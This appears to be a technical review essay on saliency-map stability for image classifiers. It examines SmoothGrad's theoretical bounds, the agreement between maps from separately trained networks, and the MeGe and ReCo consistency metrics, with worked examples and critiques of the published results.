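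The full bound, in the appendix to Choi and Farnia's paper, contains a part that doesn't shrink as $\sigma$ grows, so beyond some point more noise stops improving the bound. The formula above omits that part by assuming that the noise isn't large compared with the training data. The result is plausible, but the printed proof doesn't establish it because it has a gap. The sum over layers that makes up $P$ appears in the constant for SmoothGrad but is missing from the next line, and the final inequality has $\sqrt{d}/\sigma$ in its place.

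### Units that switch on and off

The clearest mathematical advantage of smoothing is that the SmoothGrad bound covers ReLU networks. It only requires the activation function's slope to be bounded, whereas the bound for raw gradients requires the slope to change gradually, which rules out ReLU.

A single unit shows why. Let the score be $f(x) = \max(0, x - w)$, where $w$ is a learned threshold. The raw gradient is 1 if $x$ is above $w$ and 0 if $x$ is below. If retraining shifts $w$ by 0.001, the raw gradient at an $x$ close to the threshold can go from 1 to 0. The smoothed gradient is $\Phi((x-w)/\sigma)$, which changes by at most $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of $w$. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the same shift changes it by at most 0.002.

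For ReLU networks, smoothing guarantees that small changes in the weights cause small changes in the map, and the raw gradient has no such guarantee. This guarantee does not cover how far retraining moves the weights.

### Ye and Farnia's stability theorems

Ye and Farnia compare each map with the average map for the same image over all training sets of size $n$ and all random choices made during training, rather than with the map from a best network. The loss is the distance from that average. The stability error is the largest average increase in this loss, on any image, from replacing one training example, where the average is over the random choices. In Theorem 2, they apply Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument to this loss to prove that the average gap between test and training loss is at most the stability error.

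This definition is weaker than it sounds because it compares the maps' distances from the average instead of comparing the maps directly. If a pixel's average score is 4, switching from a network that scores it 5 to one that scores it 3 doesn't count as a change, because both scores are 1 away from the average. Gong and colleagues use a stricter definition that measures the distance between the two maps, and they prove the same link to the generalisation gap.

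To bound the stability error, Ye and Farnia adapt an argument from *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) about stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, in which each step adjusts the weights using a randomly drawn training image. Run it on two training sets that differ in one image, with the same random draws. The two networks stay identical until that image comes up, which is unlikely to happen early in a large training set. After that their weights drift apart, at a limited rate. Theorem 5 turns this into a bound for the raw gradient:

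$$\text{stability error} \le \frac{\Gamma}{q\,(n-1)}\,(2cL)^{q}\,T^{1-q}, \qquad \text{with } q = \frac{1}{1+\beta c}.$$

$T$ is the number of training steps, and $\Gamma$ depends on the layers' norms (how much each can stretch a signal) and the size of the inputs. The theorem makes three assumptions about training:

- The training loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights.
- The slope of that loss changes by at most $\beta$ per unit.
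- The step size shrinks over time and never exceeds $c/t$ at step $t$.

The network must also be a plain chain of layers with limited weights, without the shortcuts between layers that a ResNet has. Theorem 6 adds a step that scales down any noisy copy whose overall size exceeds a set limit, and then multiplies the bound for SmoothGrad by

$$\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)^{q},$$

where $s$ is a number that depends only on the layers' norms.

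### How much the noise level helps

Ye and Farnia write that this multiplier is smaller than 1, which is true only if $\sigma$ is larger than $s$. For $k$ layers that all have norm 1, $s$ is $1/(k-1)$, so a ten-layer network needs noise above 0.11 and a three-layer network above 0.5. If the ten layers all have norm 2, noise above 0.0006 is enough. When $\sigma$ is below $s$, the theorem gives SmoothGrad a worse bound than the raw gradient. The worse bound can't reflect a real loss of stability, because the smoothed map approaches the raw one as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

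Because of the exponent, the theorem guarantees a smaller improvement than the factor of $1/\sigma$ described in the paper's introduction, which would halve the bound when the noise doubles. The table shows this smaller improvement for the ten-layer network with norms of 1, where $s/\sigma$ is 0.56 at $\sigma = 0.2$.

| $\beta c$ | Multiplier at $\sigma = 0.2$ | Effect of doubling $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
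| 1 | 0.75 | × 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.94 | × 0.93 |
| 99 | 0.994 | × 0.993 |

The exponent comes from a compromise in the proof. Part of the bound covers the chance that the swapped image turns up early. In that case the proof assumes the worst possible difference between the maps, which smoothing doesn't reduce. The full $1/\sigma$ would follow if the training loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. A lemma in the paper's appendix covers this case, but the training loss of a deep network isn't convex.

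In practice $\beta c$ is probably large. For their CIFAR-10 networks, Ye and Farnia lowered the step size from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve, so it was still 0.05 halfway through. If halfway was step 10,000, $c$ must be at least 500, so $\beta c$ exceeds 1 unless $\beta$ is below 0.002.

The bound can also exceed the largest possible value of the quantity it limits. Suppose the ten-layer network has $\beta c = 9$ and trains for 100 passes through 50,000 images, one image per step. If $\beta$ is at the limit the paper derives for it, the bound on stability error in Theorem 5 is about 235 times the largest possible error. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.2$ lowers the bound to about 222 times that error. Both bounds are too loose to constrain the error of real maps, and the drop between them doesn't show that the true error fell. The evidence that smoothing makes maps from separately trained networks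 more alike comes from experiments, including some in both papers.

Bounds calculated for a particular training run might be more useful than worst-case ones. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) takes this approach for predictions. It splits the effect of swapping one example into that example's direct influence at the start of training and a later drift between the two runs. Both parts can be computed for a given run. An equivalent for saliency maps would show how much of the proved advantage remains in a real network.

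### Stable maps with nothing in common

Suppose the bounds were tight and smoothing really did bring the stability error to zero. Would the map then show features of the class?

Perfect stability is compatible with any degree of similarity between the maps of different images. Suppose that every training run learns exactly the earlier score $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$. Swapping a training image then changes nothing, so the stability error is zero no matter how much the maps of two photographs differ. The error is also zero for a map that never changes, and for the shared map in the limit of very large noise.

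An untrained network also has zero stability error. Its weights depend only on the random starting point, so swapping a training image has no effect, and Theorem 5 correctly gives zero for $T = 0$. But two untrained networks with different starting points can have completely different maps. The stability error therefore covers only the portion of the network part that is due to the training data.

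In a more practical example, Gong and colleagues divide an image into groups of pixels and give every pixel the average score of its group. They prove that this never increases the interpretation loss and never worsens the stability guarantee. The proof holds for any grouping, even a single group containing every pixel, which turns the map a uniform grey. They tested different groupings on SmoothGrad maps of 200 ImageNet photographs, using the insertion test, where higher is better. Groups that followed colour and texture raised the score from 60.3 to 63.7 per cent, while random groups, which the theorem also covers, lowered it to 44.8 per cent.

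The abstract of *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* states more generally that processing what a method has learned, once the learning is over, can improve stability. SmoothGrad, grouping pixels and deleting the map are all processing of this kind.

Stability does exclude one kind of image-specific feature, highlights that appear because the network memorised the image. The image swapped out of the training set can be the one whose map we are looking at, and memorisation can't explain the highlights if the map hardly changes when the network is trained without that image. But a gazelle in an unusual pose can get an unusual map even from a network that wasn't trained on that photograph, and no stability theorem limits that.

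### Smoothing as regularisation

Choi and Farnia interpret smoothing as a form of regularisation, which restricts a model so that it fits the chance details of its training data less closely. In their account, noise reduces the map's variance across training sets but increases its bias towards a constant map. Ye and Farnia make a similar argument and report the same trade-off in networks trained on ten separate parts of ImageNet.

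The ripple example is a best case for smoothing. Let the score be $f(x) = x + 0.3\sin(10x + \varphi)$, where each training run produces its own random $\varphi$. Over many runs, the raw gradient has an average of 1 and a variance of 4.5. Smoothing at $\sigma = 0.2$ cuts the variance to 0.08 and leaves the average at 1, so it adds no bias if the goal is the average map.

Ye and Farnia instead treat each network's own raw gradient as the truth, so they count any departure from it as bias, even the removal of a ripple that exists in only one network. This makes sense for debugging that network, and they recommend less smoothing for that purpose. But one network's raw gradient is an odd standard for someone who wants to learn what distinguishes gazelles from other animals.

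Variance can also fall simply because the scores shrink. Halving every score in every map cuts the variance to a quarter and leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. Both papers' theorems use plain distances between maps, so by their measure this would be an improvement. In the ripple example the shared slope keeps its full size, so the fall in variance isn't trivial, but the theorems don't distinguish between the two cases.

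The comparison with regularisation also fails when choosing how much to smooth. We can choose the strength of a classifier's regularisation by testing it on labelled images held back from training, but we have no correct maps to test a smoothed map against. The trade-off between bias and variance therefore can't be used to find the best $\sigma$. The comparison supports only the claim that smoothing can make a map depend less on accidents of the training data, with a drawback that depends on what the map was meant to show.

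A limit on how much a smoothed map depends on training data doesn't imply that the map shows features of the class. Adding the same random ripple to the score $x_1x_2$ makes the gradient for the first feature $x_2 + 3\cos(10x_1 + \varphi)$. Smoothing again cuts the variance between training runs from 4.5 to 0.08, but the gradient still averages 1 for a photograph that contains the second feature and 0 for one that lacks it. Smoothing therefore makes the difference between the two photographs easier to see.

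## Do separately trained networks give the same smoothed map?

Separately trained networks do not give the same smoothed map, although smoothing usually makes their maps somewhat more similar. In one ImageNet experiment, two networks shared about 57 of their 500 highest-scoring pixels before smoothing and about 109 after it.

In all of these experiments, researchers train two or more networks for the same task, give them the same test image and compare their maps for the same class. The networks may differ in training photographs, random starting weights, training procedure or architecture. Because the image is the same, any difference between the maps comes from the networks.

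### Four measures of agreement

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which the theorems also use. It depends on both the size and the location of the scores.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels in two maps, ranked by brightness. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It gives dull background pixels the same weight as bright ones.

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of each map. It is the number of pixels that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one.

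The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over two pictures and averages the result

$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2s_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(s_x^2 + s_y^2 + C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $s^2$ the variance and $s_{xy}$ the covariance of the two pictures. Identical pictures score 1. The constants keep the formula from dividing by zero in blank areas. They are normally 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and they matter a great deal for saliency maps.

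### ImageNet networks with no training photograph in common

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50s on disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps on 512 test images. They averaged each map over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range. For the other comparisons they used pretrained networks from the public library TorchVision, including two ResNet-50s with different training recipes, the transformer Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T.

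| Pair of networks | SSIM, raw gradient | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Top-500 overlap, raw gradient | Top-500 overlap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s, disjoint data | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50s, different recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
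| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

The overlap rises in every row, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7, but it remains low. Even in the best case, almost four fifths of one network's top 500 pixels are missing from the other's.

The first two rows are surprisingly close. Two networks that shared no training photographs agreed slightly better than two trained on the standard ImageNet training set with different recipes. So the choice of photographs is only one source of the network part, and perhaps not the largest.

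For Integrated Gradients, smoothing raised SSIM in five of the six pairs but lowered it from 0.268 to 0.242 between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. The overlap for that pair still rose, from 0.053 to 0.121. The same two networks had the highest SSIM for raw gradients, although their overlap was lower than that of the two ResNet-50s trained on disjoint data. One possible reason for the high SSIM is that both networks begin by cutting the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which could leave the same grid in both maps. If so, part of their agreement comes from the grid rather than from the photograph or the class.

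The other exception is Grad-CAM on the two networks with disjoint data, where SSIM fell from 0.872 to 0.846 while the overlap rose from 0.110 to 0.158. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM scores to Grad-CAM's concentrated, block-like patterns, and the drop to cases where noise changed one network's map much more than the other's. Their appendix suggests another reason for the high scores. They displayed Grad-CAM as a heatmap over the photograph, and they give a separate SSIM setting for colour pictures. If they computed SSIM on those overlays, much of the 0.87 comes from the photograph both pictures share. The overlap is also hard to interpret, because one cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid covers 1,024 pixels in a ResNet-50, so the top 500 pixels may all lie around a single peak.

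### A distance that shrinks with the gradient

Ye and Farnia also measured the L2 distance between maps, with ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet. They used training sets of several sizes and repeated each comparison with three random splits. The distance fell consistently as the noise level rose.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the formula, like the theorems, doesn't correct for shrinking scores, and averaging gradients that point in different directions shrinks the scores. Two maps of length 10 at right angles have nothing in common and are 14.1 apart. If smoothing halves both lengths, the distance drops to 7.1, even though the maps are still at right angles.

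Ye and Farnia's other measures don't have this problem. Top-500 overlap depends only on the ranking. For SSIM, they used grey pictures with values from 0 to 1, so they presumably rescaled each map first. On both measures they found the strongest effect at a properly chosen noise level, whereas the L2 distance kept falling. So some of the fall in L2 distance at high noise levels probably comes from smaller gradients.

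Choi and Farnia compared SmoothGrad with the raw gradient only by the average L2 distance, and do not mention normalisation. They trained networks of five families on disjoint parts of the photograph collections CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and Caltech-256. Each part contained between a sixteenth and a half of the available training data. They varied the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 5 and the number of noisy copies from 1 to 50. The distance shrank with more training data, more noise and more copies.

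Averaging more copies would bring two networks' maps closer together even if the maps contained no signal. If the gradients of 50 noisy copies were unrelated, their average would be about a seventh as long as each gradient, and the distance between the two networks' maps would shrink by the same factor. A noise level of 5 would also hide the photograph, so closer maps at that level give little reason to trust them.

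Choi and Farnia's tables on training-set size give more familiar measures, but for Integrated Gradients and for a different comparison. They used one network to generate a small change to the image, designed to shift the centre of mass of a saliency map, and then compared the other network's maps of the original and altered images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between these maps was 0.37 with half the training data and 0.28 with a sixteenth. On TinyImageNet it fell from 0.12 to 0.03.

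Choi and Farnia reason that if the two networks had similar maps, the attacker's changes would barely affect the other network's map. The opposite seems more likely, since a change that disturbs one network's map should also disturb a similar network's. The tables suggest that maps are harder to disturb when the network was trained on more data, but they don't measure how similar two networks' maps are.

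Another plot in Choi and Farnia's paper is more directly relevant to agreement. As the training sets shrank, the correlation between the networks' maps fell faster than the correlation between their predictions, so two networks can give similar answers while their maps become less alike. Choi and Farnia also show nearly perfect agreement between Grad-CAM maps of networks that they had pre-trained on ImageNet. But both networks in each pair probably started from the same pre-trained weights, in which case they weren't really trained separately.

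### Thirty networks at a time

Comparing two networks gives only a rough estimate of how much maps vary. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained networks in sets of 30 on the same data, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training images. For each test image, they computed the mean and standard deviation of every map pixel across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the vector length of the mean map divided by the vector length of the standard deviation map.

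Shrinking every map by the same factor doesn't change this ratio, so the ratio avoids the problem with L2 distance. It also has a known floor for signed maps, since 30 unrelated maps would score about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, because their average isn't exactly zero.

For ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the raw gradient scored 0.59, meaning the noise was 70 per cent larger than the signal. After allowing for the floor, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.24 between the maps of two networks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In one hand-picked example, a photograph of a golf ball, the areas that single networks highlighted barely overlapped with the average map.

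Woerl and her co-authors applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, so the fair comparison is with unsmoothed Integrated Gradients.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unsmoothed | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 |
| Imagenette, unsmoothed | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Imagenette, smoothed | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |

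Smoothing made the maps more consistent on CIFAR-10, most of all in the deepest network. On Imagenette it made no difference to two of the networks and made the third less consistent. The smoothed figures come from only 50 images and the unsmoothed ones from a tenth of the validation set, so the small differences mean little. Still, if smoothing stabilised maps in general, it should have done so for Imagenette's larger photographs too.

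Ye and Farnia found that smoothing raised the SSIM of Integrated Gradients between their two networks from 0.270 to 0.326 and the overlap from 0.085 to 0.163. The treatment of signs may explain part of the conflict with Woerl's result. Grey saliency pictures usually show absolute values, so they look alike even if one network responds positively to an edge and another responds negatively. Woerl's average keeps the signs, so those responses cancel. Ye and Farnia also trained their two networks on different data, while Woerl's group kept the data fixed. That should have made agreement harder to find in Ye and Farnia's experiment, so it probably doesn't explain the conflict.

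Even when networks share the same data and initial weights, random choices during training make their gradients vary. When Woerl and colleagues gave all their ResNet-18 networks the same initial weights, the signal-to-noise ratio of the raw gradient rose from 0.694 to 0.830, so the noise was still larger than the signal. In a series of small networks on pictures of clothing, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra layers, ReLU units and max-pooling lowered it.

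The proposed remedy is to average the maps of many networks. As with noisy copies, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number averaged, so 30 networks improve the ratio 5.5-fold and 50 networks 7-fold. That would raise even the 0.470 in the table to about 3. Averaging 50 networks takes much more computation than SmoothGrad, because it requires 50 training runs rather than 50 backward passes through one network.

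Averaging over networks and averaging over noise may also recover different features. Woerl's team looked at maps from different networks in succession and thought that the variation came partly from networks focusing on different features of the class. If one network recognises gazelles by their horns and another by their striped flanks, an average over both networks would mark horns and stripes. Averaging over noise in the first network can't reveal stripes that it never learned to use. In this case, the part of a map that depends on the network contains real features of the class, and removing it does not bring the map closer to a full description of a gazelle.

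Another of their experiments supports this idea, though the results were judged only by eye. They generated pictures of a class much as Simonyan's group had, but used the average gradient of 20 networks. The pictures looked cleaner than those from one network and seemed to show more complete features of the class.

*Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021) also combines SmoothGrad maps from many networks and compares the combined maps with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the birds in a standard photo collection. This can test whether a combined map locates the bird, but a map could fill the outline perfectly without singling out the features that distinguish the species.

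### Chest X-rays

The clearest evidence against smoothing comes from medical images. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used rank correlation to compare maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, then from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121. Every method gave considerably different maps even when the architecture was the same. Across architectures, the maps differed most for SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients and least for Grad-CAM.

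The larger follow-up, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021), covered eight saliency methods and two public radiology datasets. For most of the methods, maps from separately trained networks agreed with each other less than did the outputs of networks trained directly to locate the abnormality.

Arun's result for SmoothGrad may be compatible with Ye and Farnia's, because rank correlation depends very little on the brightest pixels. On a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 500 make up 1 per cent. If two maps had the same top 500 pixels in the same order, but the other 99 per cent were ordered at random, their rank correlation would be 0.03. Smoothing could therefore double the overlap among the top pixels while reordering a much larger number of background pixels. The overlap matters more to anyone who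 looks at a map for its highlights. The 2020 paper is also very short and doesn't report the noise level, so I don't think it shows that smoothing generally makes networks' maps less alike.

### How well would unrelated maps agree?

An SSIM of 0.227 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated maps would score. The natural baseline is the similarity between one network's map of a gazelle and the other network's map of a different photograph. Ye and Farnia, Choi and Farnia, Woerl's group and Arun's group do not report such a comparison.

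For SSIM, the baseline could be high, and smoothing could raise it. Take two unrelated patterns with equal mean brightness. Their covariance is zero, so the formula reduces to

$$\frac{0.0009}{2s^2 + 0.0009},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation within the window. With $s = 0.048$ the score is 0.163, and with $s = 0.039$ it is 0.227. These are exactly Ye and Farnia's scores before and after smoothing. A slight loss of local contrast could thus produce the whole gain without any agreement between the networks. Real maps vary in contrast from place to place, so this calculation doesn't show that it happened, only that SSIM can't rule it out.

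Other results in the same paper point to this weakness. MoreauGrad leaves most of the map blank, and the blank areas of two maps match even when their highlights are in different places. Its maps had an SSIM of 0.621 between the two networks, nearly four times that of the raw gradient, but their top-500 overlap was 0.118, less than twice the raw gradient's.

Averaging neighbouring pixels has a similar effect. Gong and colleagues found low SSIM between separately trained networks for almost all the methods they tested, and much higher SSIM after they grouped the pixels. They based the groups on the photograph, so both maps had the same borders whatever the networks had learned. Very large groups lowered SSIM again.

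Integrated Gradients also puts the photograph directly into the map, because it multiplies the averaged gradient by each pixel's difference from a baseline image. Two networks' maps of the same photograph therefore share that factor. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The Integrated Gradients maps still looked remarkably like the originals, and their SSIM and rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, while the raw gradient maps changed. The shared factor could be why Integrated Gradients has a higher SSIM than the raw gradient for every pair that Ye and Farnia tested.

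Top-500 overlap is the most convincing of the measures because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores or the contrast. Two sets of 500 pixels chosen at random from the whole image would share about 5, for an overlap of 0.005, far below the observed 0.061 for raw maps and 0.122 for smoothed maps. But saliency maps concentrate on part of the image, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If both networks' top 500 pixels were scattered at random within the same region of 4,350 pixels, they would share about 57, as the raw maps did. In a region of 2,300 pixels, they would share about 109, as the smoothed maps did. The doubling could therefore mean that the two networks' maps highlight the same details more often, or only that both maps concentrate on a smaller part of the object.

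Maps of other photographs would also be a useful baseline here. People tend to place their subject near the middle of the frame, so even maps of a gazelle and a fireboat should overlap more than random sets do. Only the overlap beyond that level depends on what is in the photograph.

### The same agreement from different mixtures

Suppose that a better experiment confirmed the gain. It would still leave open how much of the stable map belongs to the class and how much to the image. We can see this by giving each part a variance, with $C$ for the class, $I$ for the image and $N$ for the network, and assuming that the parts are independent. The correlation between two networks' maps of one image is then

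$$\frac{C + I}{C + I + N}.$$

The correlation between maps of two different images of the class, each from a different network, is $C/(C+I+N)$ if the objects line up. The table starts from a correlation of 0.25 between networks, which is close to the cosine similarity implied by Woerl's figure for the raw gradient, and shows three ways smoothing could double it.

| | $C$ | $I$ | $N$ | Same image, two networks | Two images of the class, two networks |
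|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before smoothing | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Only the network part shrinks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The image part shrinks too | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| The class part shrinks too | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

All three smoothed maps would look equally good in a retraining experiment, even though the class accounts for half of what the networks agree on in the first case, five sixths in the second and one sixth in the third. A higher correlation between images of a class isn't enough to tell the cases apart either, because it doubles in the first case although the balance between class and image hasn't changed. Dividing the last column by the one before it does distinguish them. Ye and Farnia's two trained networks would be enough to estimate this ratio on a set of aligned images, with no further training.

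## Does a map survive when its own image is left out of training?

The maps of two gazelles can't be compared pixel by pixel, because ordinary photographs don't line up. In *How Good Is Your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2022) proposed a test that needs only one image. They train one network with a photograph and another without it, then compare the two networks' maps of that photograph. If the maps agree, the network must have learned the highlighted features from other photographs. On this test SmoothGrad barely beats the raw gradient on small images and does worse on ImageNet.

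### Why not compare maps across images?

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) begins with the intuition that a general explanation holds for many images. He rejects measuring the distance between those images' maps as a test of this, because objects in natural images shift, change size and rotate. Two maps can therefore be far apart even though the network used the same feature, as with the gazelle's eye. They can also match when the network used different features. For example, both may highlight the centre of the frame, where one photograph has horns and the other a striped flank.

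Lining up the objects would help with the eye, but it wouldn't prevent all false matches, because the same patch of flank could matter for its colour in one photograph and for its stripes in another.

The argument is convincing for everyday photographs but weaker for Fashion-MNIST, one of the datasets the researchers used, whose small grey pictures each show one item of clothing in the middle of the frame. They could have compared maps across images there, at least roughly, but they used single-image distances for that dataset too.

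Their substitute borrows the idea of algorithmic stability from Bousquet and Elisseeff. In Fel's example, a network recognises pandas, and its map for a photograph of one panda should mark the dark areas around the eyes whether or not that photograph was in the training set.

### The procedure

Retraining a network once for every image would take far too long, so the group removes images in large batches.

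1. Split the dataset at random into $k$ equal parts, called folds. The group used five.
2. Train $k$ networks of the same architecture, each on all the folds except one, and check that their accuracies are similar.
3. Pick an image. One network has not trained on it and the other $k-1$ have. Compute a map of the image from every network.
4. Measure the distance between the map from the network that didn't train on the image and each of the other maps. Five folds give four distances per image.
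5. Put a distance in the set $S^=$ if both networks classified the image correctly, and in $S^{\neq}$ if only one did. Ignore it if both were wrong.

Pairs of networks that both trained on the image are left out, because they may have memorised it and agree for that reason.

The first score, mean generalisability or MeGe, uses only the distances in $S^=$:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar\delta}, \qquad \bar\delta = \text{the average distance in } S^=.$$

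An average distance of 0.25 gives $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and identical maps give 1.

### ReCo and its two rates

The second score, relative consistency or ReCo, is based on the idea that one explanation should not justify two contradictory predictions. Maps should be close when both networks are right and far apart when only one is. ReCo measures how well a single threshold $\lambda$ separates the two sets of distances. With $S$ for both sets together, the paper defines

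$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^= : \delta \le \lambda\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta \le \lambda\}|}, \qquad \text{TNR}(\lambda) = \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq} : \delta > \lambda\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta > \lambda\}|},$$

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\lambda \in S}\; \text{TPR}(\lambda) + \text{TNR}(\lambda) - 1.$$

TPR is the share of distances at or below the threshold that come from pairs where both networks were right. TNR is the share of distances above the threshold that come from pairs where only one was right.

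Suppose $S^=$ contains the distances 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and $S^{\neq}$ contains 0.35 and 0.50. The average of $S^=$ is 0.25, so MeGe is 0.8 again.

| Threshold | TPR | TNR | TPR + TNR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

ReCo is 0.80. At a threshold of 0.50 no distance is left above, so TNR would be zero divided by zero.

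The printed definitions differ from the usual ones, in which the true positive rate is the share of $S^=$ below the threshold and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of $S^{\neq}$ above it. With the usual definitions, the best threshold in the example is 0.30 and the score is 0.75. With the printed ones, even a single distance above the threshold can produce a perfect TNR, as the last row of the table shows.

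The published scores seem to come from the usual rates rather than the printed formula. The printed formula can't give a score below the share of $S^{\neq}$ among all the distances if the smallest distance belongs to $S^=$. That share was probably around a tenth, since the group's ImageNet networks were about 88 per cent accurate, but SmoothGrad's published ReCo is 0.02.

ReCo is also in tension with Fel's argument against comparing images. He points out that two maps can mark the same pixels for different reasons. Two networks could likewise both rely on the animal's head, with one classifying it as a gazelle and the other as a goat. Their maps would match while their predictions differed, without contradiction, because a map marks where the evidence is, not how the network interprets it.

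A high ReCo can also arise without any link between map and prediction. Networks disagree mostly about difficult images. If blurred photographs get erratic maps whatever the networks predict, and clear photographs get steady ones, $S^{\neq}$ will come mostly from blurred photographs and $S^=$ mostly from clear ones. The two sets would then separate well even if the predictions had no effect on the maps.

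### SmoothGrad against the raw gradient

In *Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, Fel and Vigouroux (2020) tested the scores on four collections of small images, including CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and EuroSAT, which has 27,000 satellite images in ten classes. The group later added 50 classes of ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. They used ResNet-18s for the small images and ResNet-50s for ImageNet. SmoothGrad averaged the gradients over 60 noisy copies of each image, with $\sigma = 0.2$.

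| | MeGe, raw gradient | MeGe, SmoothGrad | ReCo, raw gradient | ReCo, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.449 | 0.457 | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.495 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| EuroSAT | 0.410 | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.304 | 0.362 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Smoothing produces a notable gain only on Fashion-MNIST. On the other small images it changes the scores by less than 0.01, and on ImageNet it lowers both scores, with ReCo falling almost to zero.

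The comparison isn't quite fair to SmoothGrad. According to the formulas in the appendix, the raw gradient maps use absolute values, while the SmoothGrad maps keep their signs. Signs can hide agreement between two networks, as they may have in Woerl's results, and this could explain some of the drop on ImageNet. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the small images had the same mismatch and SmoothGrad still did slightly better on them.

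The choice of distance between maps also matters. Fel and Vigouroux tested six distances by moving a bright spot step by step across a blank image and by adding more and more noise to a picture. All six grew as they should, but SSIM and the L2 distance varied more from one batch of noise to the next, a measure of overlap was unstable for small highlights, and the distance based on moving scores around was slow to compute. They chose one minus the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation. Because of the absolute value, the distance between two networks' maps is zero even if one ranks the pixels in exactly the opposite order to the other.

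That distance cannot exceed 1, so MeGe should not fall below 0.5, yet most of the scores in the table do. Even without the absolute value, the distance could not exceed 2 and MeGe could not fall below 0.33, but the score for Fashion-MNIST is 0.304. The group must have computed something other than the stated distance, or scaled it differently. The scores can still rank methods on one dataset, but converting them back into average distances would be a mistake.

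The tables also give no confidence intervals. A dataset of 60,000 images yields up to 240,000 distances, but they all come from the same five networks, or ten pairs, so a gap of 0.004 could easily change sign with five new networks. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) studied how explanations vary with the randomness of training and concluded that no single measure captures the whole problem. They favour correlation for comparing many designs, partly because it allows simple confidence intervals, and box plots for examining individual models.

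### Other methods and damaged networks

The group's comparison also includes Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the derivatives differently, and RISE, which uses no gradients. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the class score changes.

| | MeGe, CIFAR-10 | ReCo, CIFAR-10 | ReCo, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
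| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

On CIFAR-10, all of these methods have a higher MeGe than SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, Fel calls the advantage artificial, because both multiply the gradient by the image. On Fashion-MNIST, where much of each picture is black, the multiplication sets the same background pixels to zero in every network's map. The two methods score 0.904 and 0.906 there, about three times the raw gradient's 0.304.

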